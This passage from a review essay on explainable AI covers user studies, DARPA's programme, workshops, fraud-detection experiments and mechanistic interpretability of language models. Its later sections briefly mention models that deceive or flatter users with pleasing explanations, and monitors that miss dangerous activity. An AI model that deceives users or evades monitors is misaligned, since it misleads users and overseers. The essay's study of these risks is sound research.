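That is a strong argument against inventing more methods without a measure of success, but a weaker one for starting with formal definitions. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became computer vision's standard benchmark, but ImageNet needed only labelled pictures and an agreed score, not a formal definition of seeing. The paper's position on benchmarks is also slightly awkward, because it lists an "ImageNet" for explainable AI among its open problems while opposing a single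 universal benchmark for tests with people. A collection of tasks, each with its own users and score, would fit both positions and look a lot like the decision problems of Guo and colleagues.

### Where a researcher would begin

If a team invented a new attribution method for loan officers, Vaughan and Wallach would have the team talk to officers. Guo and colleagues would have the team examine past loans and the decisions officers make without help. Pičulin and colleagues would want a well-designed trial, and Moshkovitz and colleagues would ask exactly what the scores mean.

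The effort each test takes is a good guide to the order. Checking the theoretical value requires only past cases with known outcomes, and checking the human-complementary value requires only people's unaided decisions, so the team could abandon a hopeless task before running a trial. But both checks assume that the team has picked the right decision, which it can learn only from the officers. Computed tests can then rule out methods that misdescribe the model. After that, only a trial can show whether officers decide better.

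On this view, researchers first need to state which decision an explanation is meant to support. Formal definitions matter most for the computed tests, since a program can't check a property that nobody has specified. They matter less in the trial, which measures whether officers catch more of the model's mistakes. They become essential again when there is no decision to score, as when an applicant demands the true reason for a refusal.

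These changes will remain rare as long as researchers get more credit for a new method than for a careful test of an old one. Vaughan helped write both the 2021 chapter and the 2026 paper, and had to repeat much of the first appeal in the second.

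## Have workshops, funding and joint projects brought the communities together?

Funding and joint projects have produced some good experiments and a small group of researchers who work in both communities, but have not visibly changed the content of most machine-learning papers on explanation.

### Why the communities stay apart

The usual explanation for the shortage of user studies in machine learning is that they are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer this reason only "anecdotally". A fraud-detection experiment by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, gives some idea of the burden. It compared seven versions of a screen and needed 500 decisions for each, or 3,500 in total, all from professional fraud analysts who had to fit them around their normal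 work.

The cost of recruiting participants is a better explanation for why few machine-learning papers test explanations on experts than for why most don't test them on anyone, even crowd workers, who are much easier to recruit.

Separate venues are another likely cause. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) mentions recent workshops on explanation at machine-learning conferences, a general AI conference and HCI conferences. A researcher could therefore discuss the subject regularly without leaving their own community.

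The communities also seem to reward different contributions. Of the 617 machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% proposed a new method. That fits the common complaint that reviewers want novelty and undervalue careful tests of existing methods. But all the papers had been accepted, so it is unclear from them whether reviewers reject user studies or researchers rarely submit them. Finding out would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones.

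Miller and colleagues blame a more basic problem, that the people who understand a model best end up designing explanations for themselves. Their evidence is the small reading list from 2017, on which only one paper had derived its algorithm from social science data. This is weak evidence about motives, since LIME's inventors scored zero for using social science, yet Miller and colleagues praise them for running their own experiments to learn how people judge explanations. The robot experiment, in which AI students read more into unlabelled numbers than crowd workers did, is better evidence that technical training changes how people see an explanation.

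### What DARPA's money bought

DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which ran for four years from May 2017, put methods, psychology and user studies under one budget. Eleven teams developed explainable models and the interfaces to go with them. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The teams worked on helping analysts sift through large amounts of data and helping operators manage autonomous systems such as drones.

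A team couldn't finish its work with a computed score, because DARPA required experiments on people. Gunning, who created the programme, and Aha, who led its evaluation, describe four conditions for the first round:

1. The new system without its explanations.
2. The same system with an explanation of every decision or action.
3. The same system with some parts of the explanations removed.
4. A conventional state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

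Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The third helps show which parts of an explanation matter. Comparing the first with the fourth shows whether making the model explainable reduced performance, a trade-off that DARPA expected. None of the four conditions used a placebo explanation.

By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, who took over from Gunning as manager. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through a study, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example on crowdsourcing sites. A local ethics board and then a defence department office had to approve each study.

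The psychology team contributed more to the experiments than to the algorithms. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), grew by nearly 200 references in about a year and gained a section on how researchers had tested AI systems on people. DARPA had also wanted a computational model of explanation, a theory precise enough to run as a program and check against the teams' results, but this proved too ambitious. The team instead described how an explanation might help by changing the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), which then affects how well they do the task and how far they trust the system. The evaluators used this description to decide what to measure.

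One development team, at Rutgers University, built its method on a theory of learning. The team treated explanation as teaching, and its software picked the examples that would best teach a person how a model makes decisions. The team worked with GE Healthcare on a model that detects collapsed lungs in medical images. Radiologists who saw the examples could predict the model's answer better than they could identify the condition. The examples had apparently taught them about the model, which is useful for checking it but does not necessarily improve diagnosis.

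Another team found that writing for users was much harder than writing for developers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a main experiment in which people played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They played alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the helpers after seeing explanations of them. The helpers were good in some situations and bad in others, so players had a strong incentive to learn which was which. Many began with "impressively wrong mental models", and the researchers concluded that better models improved teamwork. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because players saw the explanations last.

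Several findings in Turek's summary of the programme's user studies agree with experiments elsewhere. People preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust more than explanations did.

Turek reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bansal and by He, in which explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The difference may come from the tasks. A StarCraft player learns over a whole game when to rely on a helper, while a person judging reviews sees a separate argument for each answer. But Turek gives the finding in a single line, without effect sizes, so it can't outweigh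 experiments whose effect sizes are reported in full.

The programme's results are also hard to compare with each other. DARPA planned to have every team work on common problems, but decided that it would learn more from a variety of tasks. The Naval Research Laboratory then scored the design of each user study, including its participants, task and analysis. This scoring probably raised the quality of the studies, but it did not show which team's explanations worked best.

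The programme had some success in bringing researchers together. Its managers concluded that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with HCI researchers or experimental psychologists. They also found that researchers tend to stay within one field and often need a push to work across fields. The programme provided that push until its funding ended in 2021. While it was running, the share of new methods with a user study stayed at around 20% at the conferences Nauta and colleagues examined. There is no sign that other researchers rushed to copy the programme's twelve teams, which could hardly have changed that figure by themselves.

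### Workshops on both sides

The HCXAI workshops have met at CHI every year since 2021. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues report in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2022) that the first workshop attracted over 100 participants from more than 14 countries, and that the organisers accepted 24 of more than 50 submissions. Participants came from machine learning, law, psychology, public policy, design and data visualization. The organisers don't say how many came from each field, so machine-learning researchers could have made up anywhere from a few to half of the participants.

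The early workshops discussed how to evaluate explanations, what "human-centered" means in different settings, and how companies could use explanations to manipulate people. In 2024, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues asked in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* whether looking inside the model was still a realistic goal for large language models. The sixth workshop, in 2026, was about AI agents. Its abstract, also titled *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, argues that existing approaches fail for systems that plan several steps and use tools, because users need to understand the whole chain of actions an agent might set off.

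The organisers tried to reach machine-learning researchers by advertising on mailing lists for NeurIPS and AAAI, a general AI conference. They also held the first three workshops online, so nobody had to travel to an HCI conference to attend. But the workshop is still part of CHI, and machine-learning researchers who never think about users are the least likely to see a reason to attend.

Machine-learning conferences have hosted similar events. In 2022 NeurIPS held a workshop on human-centered AI, which included a panel on explanation and a paper calling for users to help design explanations. Two of the workshop's seven organisers, Q. Vera Liao and Hal Daumé III, had also organised that year's HCXAI workshop, as had Elizabeth Watkins, one of the paper's authors. A few people already active in both communities therefore linked the two events.

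The two communities also have more permanent meeting places. In their call for papers, the organizers of the 2025 workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI, a general AI conference, included a human-centered track and asked for work that crosses disciplines. They also encouraged submissions of papers that the main conference's human-centered track had rejected, though a workshop paper usually counts for less in a researcher's career. IUI, which publishes work between AI and HCI, received a record 561 full papers for 2026, according to its call for workshop papers. That growth may have little to do with explanation, since most AI systems now need an interface.

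The 2023 NeurIPS workshop "XAI in Action" had the most traceable effect on machine learning. Its organisers had noticed that authors often justified new methods by mentioning high-stakes uses or users' trust, but rarely demonstrated either. They asked for papers on real applications, but Srinivas, one of the organisers, recalls that they got surprisingly few. A favourite was about improving solar cell manufacturing.

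They first planned to write up what they had seen at this workshop and at a 2024 workshop on interpretable models. Then they wondered whether the useful applications were hidden inside companies or in other academic fields, and surveyed people who used the methods. The survey and an analysis of conference papers became a 2026 ICML paper, in which Moshkovitz and colleagues ask machine-learning researchers to define their goals before inventing more methods. Four of the six workshop organisers are among the paper's ten authors.

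The organisers invited applied work at one of the largest machine-learning conferences, where it would have had a ready audience, but few people had any to submit. Inviting submissions can publicise existing work, but it doesn't fund a year of collaboration with a factory or a bank to produce more.

### Redoing the fraud experiment

A machine-learning group at Carnegie Mellon University has reported two collaborations with people outside its field. One was the study with Feedzai in which popular explanation methods did not help fraud analysts. An earlier experiment in the same setting had reached the opposite conclusion.

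*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) studied an online retailer where a model gives every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves transactions that score below 500 and blocks those above 617. Analysts review the uncertain ones in between, using details such as the shipping address and the credit card's history. In the study, three analysts made such decisions with and without explanations, and the researchers credited the explanations with a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

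Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts but changed the experiment to resemble their job more closely:

| | Earlier experiment | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50%, balanced artificially | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions |
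| Explanations tested | LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of this job because it treats all mistakes as equal. At the real rate of fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate and catch no fraud at all. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

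regret = [ Σ (β + δλ)v over blocked honest sales + Σ αv over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all honest sales

Here v is the value of a transaction and λ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of v. When an analyst blocks an honest sale, β is the chance of losing that sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer's future business. α is the cost of approving a fraud, per dollar.

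Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and α is 2 (all invented values), and that the honest sales under review total $10,000. Perfect decisions would then be worth $20,000. Two analysts who each make one mistake are equally accurate, but the one who blocks an honest $20 sale loses $12, a regret of 0.06%, while the one who approves a $1,000 fraud loses $2,000, a regret of 10%.

With these changes, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three methods improved decisions more than the model's score alone did. Sérgio Jesus, the first author of the earlier study, was on the team that revised it. Several things changed at once, so it's unclear which one removed the benefit. The experiment also involved very few analysts, all at one company, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a larger one elsewhere. It does show that a test with real experts and real data can easily mislead if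 researchers misjudge what the experts are trying to achieve.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found a different fault in an earlier joint project by Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that included SHAP explanations than with no system. But they never used the system without the explanations, so its predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement.

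### Matching papers to reviewers

The group's second project was about academic peer review. At a large conference, a model scores how well each reviewer's past work matches a submitted paper, and a senior reviewer chooses from the best matches, usually in a hurry. According to *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), 20% of the senior reviewers in a survey about language-processing conferences found these scores of little or no use.

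This time the researchers began with a cheaper substitute. They worked with Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review, to design a similar task for crowd workers, who had to match a summary to the right article from a set of candidates. Some workers saw only the model's scores, while others also saw highlighted text.

AIhub reports that most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, and SHAP failed to highlight that phrase clearly. The person choosing needed to know what set one article apart from the others, and Tim Miller had found this kind of contrast in everyday explanations.

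The researchers then designed a method specifically for this task that highlights similar passages in the two documents. People did better with it than with the scores alone or with the standard explanations, even though it doesn't explain the model. The group had set out to test explanations but ended up recommending that researchers give people whatever information helps with a particular decision.

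That recommendation is reasonable, but the group's broader conclusion that existing methods "are not useful for decision-making" goes further than two projects can support. The new method also had an advantage because its inventors designed it for the task they tested it on. Nobody had yet tried it with actual senior reviewers.

The group has also tried to make testing cheaper. Its researchers train a second model to simulate a user's task, such as detecting fraud from the transaction, the risk score and the explanation. If the model can't do the task well with a particular explanation, that explanation probably isn't worth a user study. The simulated users at Feedzai gave the same negative result as the analysts. Simulated users can't show how a person will misread an explanation, so they are suitable only for deciding which methods to test on people.

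Both projects brought together machine-learning researchers and experts in a task, who are not necessarily HCI researchers. The fraud analysts, for example, knew what fraud looks like, but designing an experiment about their decisions takes other skills. Valerie Chen, who worked on both projects, later worked more closely with people who study users. She, Liao, Vaughan and Bansal studied how people's intuitions affect their reliance on AI.

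### Signs of uptake

If the two communities were coming together, machine-learning researchers would probably read the human-centered agendas and then work differently. There is some evidence that they are reading them. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they "echo" calls from human-centered researchers, and cite Liao, Ehsan and others. ICML published that paper and, a year earlier, one by Pičulin and colleagues calling for better user studies. Author teams in general have also become more mixed across academic fields, but that trend doesn't show whether HCI and machine-learning researchers are working together.

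Evidence from ordinary papers is less encouraging. Suh and colleagues examined 253 papers that mentioned testing on people. Only 11 (4%) cited the 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues, which urged researchers to do such testing. Six of those 11 had tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the whole set, so researchers who cited the paper were apparently no more likely to run tests.

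Eleven papers are too few to be conclusive, and citations of one short workshop paper are a crude measure. An author influenced by it might instead cite Tim Miller's much longer review of the social science. Citations of the 2017 paper have also risen, from roughly 15 in 2018–2019 to 100 in 2023–2024. The literature on explanation grew quickly over the same years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of researchers had read the paper.

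### A useful division of labour?

Perhaps the communities don't need to come much closer. Inventing an algorithm and running a sound experiment on people are different skills, and few researchers have time to master both. Even Miller and colleagues consider purely computational problems worth studying.

Separate testing also has an advantage over joint projects, because inventors want their method to succeed and may not notice when an experiment favours it. Other researchers had to point out that the anaesthetists had never used the system without SHAP.

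Suh and colleagues compare explanation methods to drugs, which no company would sell without clinical trials, however promising the biology. They use the comparison to criticise researchers who don't test their methods, but it also supports a division of labour. The chemist who makes a drug doesn't usually run the trial, but the requirement that someone run it before the drug goes on sale protects patients.

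DARPA's programme required every team to test its system on people, and an outside laboratory judged the tests. Explainable AI as a whole has no such requirement. A bank can install a method as soon as it is available as free software, while a proper test on loan officers may come years later or not at all. If that test goes badly, the result may appear at CHI, where the people improving the method are unlikely to see it.

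## Does research on the internals of language models repeat the separation?

Research on the internals of language models largely repeats the separation. Researchers in this area seldom test their explanations on people outside it. But many of them want a scientific account of the model and don't claim to help users such as loan officers or doctors, so the lack of user studies is not always a failing. There has also been a split between these researchers and language-processing researchers, who were already asking much the same questions.

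Research on internals is now more common than research on the attribution methods that many of the user experiments tested. Of the 617 machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of recognisable ideas. This topic includes work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding such ideas inside a network. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps for 18%. A paper could count under several topics, so concept-based and mechanistic work together made up between 31% and 50% of the total.

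### Taking a language model apart

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often compare it to working out the source code of a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it.

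One of the field's successes is an explanation of how language models repeat earlier text. A language model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment, over and over. If "Mary Smith" appears in a passage and "Mary" appears again later, the model tends to predict "Smith" next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small model does this with two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One head records at each position which word came just before, so the position of "Smith" carries the information that "Mary" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "Mary", the other head finds the position carrying that information and makes "Smith" more likely. Disabling heads in experiments confirmed that the model relies on them to use earlier text.

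A feature attribution could show that the earlier "Smith" influenced the prediction. The account of the two heads shows how.

Most of a model does not come apart so neatly. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model is trying to encode more features than it has dimensions for, so it spreads each one over several neurons. ("Feature" here means a pattern that the network represents internally, not an input such as an applicant's income.)

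In a network with two neurons and three features, feature A could set the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87), and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three features, so nobody can tell from its activity alone which one is present. The activity of both neurons is enough to tell, as long as the features rarely occur at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the features. Researchers train it on x, the recorded activity of part of the language model. It converts x into a longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, none below zero, and then uses that list to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. In a common version, training minimises

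‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the list to zero, and λ sets how strongly. In the toy network, the activity (1, 0) could mean one unit of A, or two units of A, one of B and one of C, because the extra amounts cancel out. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

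Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model writes a label, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". A large model can yield millions of features, far too many to label by hand.

The labels are less reliable as explanations than they seem. The same network yields fewer broad features or more narrow ones depending on the experimenters' settings, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that there is no principled basis for choosing between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly shown features to be interpretable when they match easily recognised patterns in text. It is less clear that features capture deeper aspects of a model's behaviour.

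The usefulness of the features is also unsettled. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to draw conclusions about effectiveness.

### Who is supposed to read the explanation?

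Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from those for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which address why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic research, which addresses how it solves a whole class of problems. The refused loan applicant wants to know about one decision. A complete account of the lender's model might be enormous, and the applicant might still not learn from it what to change.

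Research that seeks only scientific understanding therefore does not need lay users. But scientists can also misread explanations, as the data scientists in Kaur's experiment did with charts designed for people like them. A researcher who decides what a feature means after looking at a few dozen texts could make the same kind of mistake. Testing researchers on new texts would show how often they do.

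Some scientific claims are also claims about people. Sharkey and colleagues mention a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to top grandmasters. To show that people can learn these concepts, the researchers had to try teaching them to someone.

Other goals concern people outside the laboratory. In a short section on human-computer interaction, Sharkey and colleagues name three groups who could benefit: engineers, auditors looking for bias or safety problems, and ordinary users. For users, they describe a proposed dashboard that would display the internal features influencing a chatbot's answers during the conversation and could show a warning if a safety-relevant feature became active.

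That section is only two paragraphs long. An appendix adds 11 specific questions about interfaces, auditors and end users, including "How do we make complex model mechanisms understandable to non-experts?" The questions are sensible, but most are about what to build. None is about what auditors or users want to know, or how to find out whether a dashboard helps them.

The main text also states as fact that transparency helps users calibrate their trust. The experiments by Bansal and by He give good reason to doubt this, because explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong answers. A dashboard could have the same effect when it shows no warning, because users may conclude that the answer is safe. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors built on sparse autoencoders can miss dangerous activity without any sign that something is wrong.

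Misunderstanding can reach policy makers too. Sharkey and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, a claim they call false.

### A place for people in evaluation

The review by Barez and colleagues gives users a more definite role. It questions the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, which it calls "largely untested", and proposes evaluating mechanistic methods on five dimensions. Four concern the model:

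- whether the method credits the right components with the behaviour
- how much of the behaviour those components account for
- whether the findings survive changes such as a new random seed
- whether the components really cause the behaviour

The fifth is human interpretability, or whether people can understand and use the explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour, and how much more often they fix its errors, when they have the explanation. Both are better than asking people whether they understand, since Kaur's data scientists felt confident while missing most of the planted problems.

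They also suggest checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is how often two people agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 features as relevant to safety, and only four of their choices match. They agree on 88 features, the four that both marked and the 84 that neither did, but they would agree on about 82 if they each marked 10 at random. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is low for judgements about safety.

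Barez and colleagues want researchers to report on all five dimensions, but their advice on specific methods is less demanding. For sparse autoencoders, the priority they list under human interpretability is that different annotators, human or model, describe features consistently. Two annotators can agree that a feature responds to Python code even if the feature doesn't help anyone fix a program. Barez and colleagues do say their priorities don't rule out other measures.

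Researchers often test labels automatically instead. One language model writes a label, and another uses it to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. If the predictions match the feature's real activity, the label passes. Researchers can check millions of labels this way, but on Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale this is functional evaluation, because no person has to understand the labels. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts review a random sample, for instance 5%.

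They also complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful. This seems to conflict with the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which far more papers claimed to test faithfulness than to have run a user study. Both may be right if "understandable" often means that the explanation made sense to the people who produced it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point elsewhere, noting that researchers often validate methods by "intuitive plausibility".

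The wording of a result also matters. Barez and colleagues want a team that has examined only part of a model to write that it found no mechanism for deception in that part, rather than that none exists. This is good scientific practice, but it protects a regulator only if the regulator notices the difference. HCI researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether regulators do.

Little is known so far about how users understand mechanistic explanations. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts mechanistic techniques for non-experts, finds that almost all research on how people read model explanations has studied other methods, mainly attribution. It also reports that existing mechanistic tools assume technical knowledge, and that researchers have not established whether non-experts can use mechanistic explanations productively. The closest earlier attempt it identifies is an interactive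 explainer that uses fixed examples instead of readers' own prompts.

Work on image models shows that such studies are feasible. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Borowski and others asked people to predict which pictures would strongly activate part of a network. They did better after seeing ordinary photographs that activated it than after seeing images synthesised to reveal what it responds to. The inventors of the synthesis method could not have learned this by looking at the images themselves.

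Some AI agents now use mechanistic tools to investigate other models. Barez and colleagues report that current tools gave these agents no clear advantage. An agent's success with a tool would not show that a human auditor could use it.

### A model that acts as a teacher

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a method centred on the person, in which a language model would explain itself, or another model, in conversation. The explaining model would track what the person knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The aim is to help people build a better mental model of the AI, an idea with a long history in HCI.

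The proposal comes from Google DeepMind and crosses some of the usual boundaries. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 scale for evaluating explanations, wrote it with Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, and others. In one imagined example, a chess program works out which ideas a player nearly understands, then sets puzzles that lead to a concept no human has used. In another, researchers switch off parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to an awake patient during an operation.

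These examples are hypothetical, and the over-reliance on the chatbot in He and colleagues' loan experiment is not encouraging. That chatbot was not designed to teach people about the system, so the experiment doesn't test the proposal directly. But a model that can predict what its listener finds convincing could be even more persuasive when it is wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that a model trained to please users may give the explanation it predicts they will find satisfying.

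Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and recommend inspecting the internals directly when the stakes are high. Researchers could also use each approach to check the other. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to a feature, they can suppress that feature and see whether the answer changes. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, while the user still has an explanation they can question.

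Conversation also makes evaluation harder. Each person's replies shape the explanation, so two people may get very different accounts of the same behaviour, and researchers can't easily improve the method using a computed score alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for people, but they still consider it essential to measure results such as faster debugging. A machine-learning team that adopted their proposal would therefore find it hard to avoid user studies.

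"Agentic" in their title describes the model that does the explaining. HCI researchers have taken up the separate problem of explaining what AI agents do, for example at the 2026 HCXAI workshop. Someone whose agent booked the wrong flight needs to know how it planned the trip, what it found on each website and where it went wrong. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that mechanistic research mostly examined how a model makes a prediction at a single step. An agent's plan may depend on thousands of predictions and on information from outside the model, so even a perfect account of one step could leave the user's question unanswered.

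### An older split over language models

Mechanistic researchers have also been divided from language-processing researchers who study the internals of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace this division to how the field began. Language-processing researchers were analysing neural networks by 2016. They started a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

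That same year, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish the study of internal circuits from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability research on images and were attracting growing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision, but when its practitioners turned to language models in 2021, others in that field had already been pursuing similar goals with similar methods for years.

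The newcomers often came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning, and many took up the work because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it could speed up dangerous progress. Many language-processing researchers didn't know that the other community existed. When mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, members of the older community accused them of reinventing existing tools and ignoring about five years of research.

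Saphra and Wiegreffe support this history with papers, public posts and a panel discussion, but they do not measure how often the groups cited each other. Both had published in the older tradition, and they give its complaints more space. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the mechanistic side replied that its detailed analysis gave deeper insights into how models behave.

The two groups have since moved closer. Mechanistic interpretability attracted students and millions of dollars in grants, and many language-processing researchers adopted its name. By 2024 "mechanistic" could mean a search for causes inside a network, any study of its internals, the work of one particular community, or interpretability research in general. Saphra is now a co-author of the review by Barez and colleagues, which describes scattered communities converging under the term. But in 2024 the groups still tended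 to prefer different venues.

Like the divide between machine learning and HCI, this split involves separate venues, confusing vocabulary and overlooked earlier work. It should be easier to close, because language-processing and mechanistic researchers both study models and share many methods. A language-processing researcher could join the mechanistic community without learning to run a different kind of experiment. But a mechanistic researcher who wants to know whether auditors can use a feature label has to recruit auditors, design a task and measure how well they do it, and neither community specialises in that.
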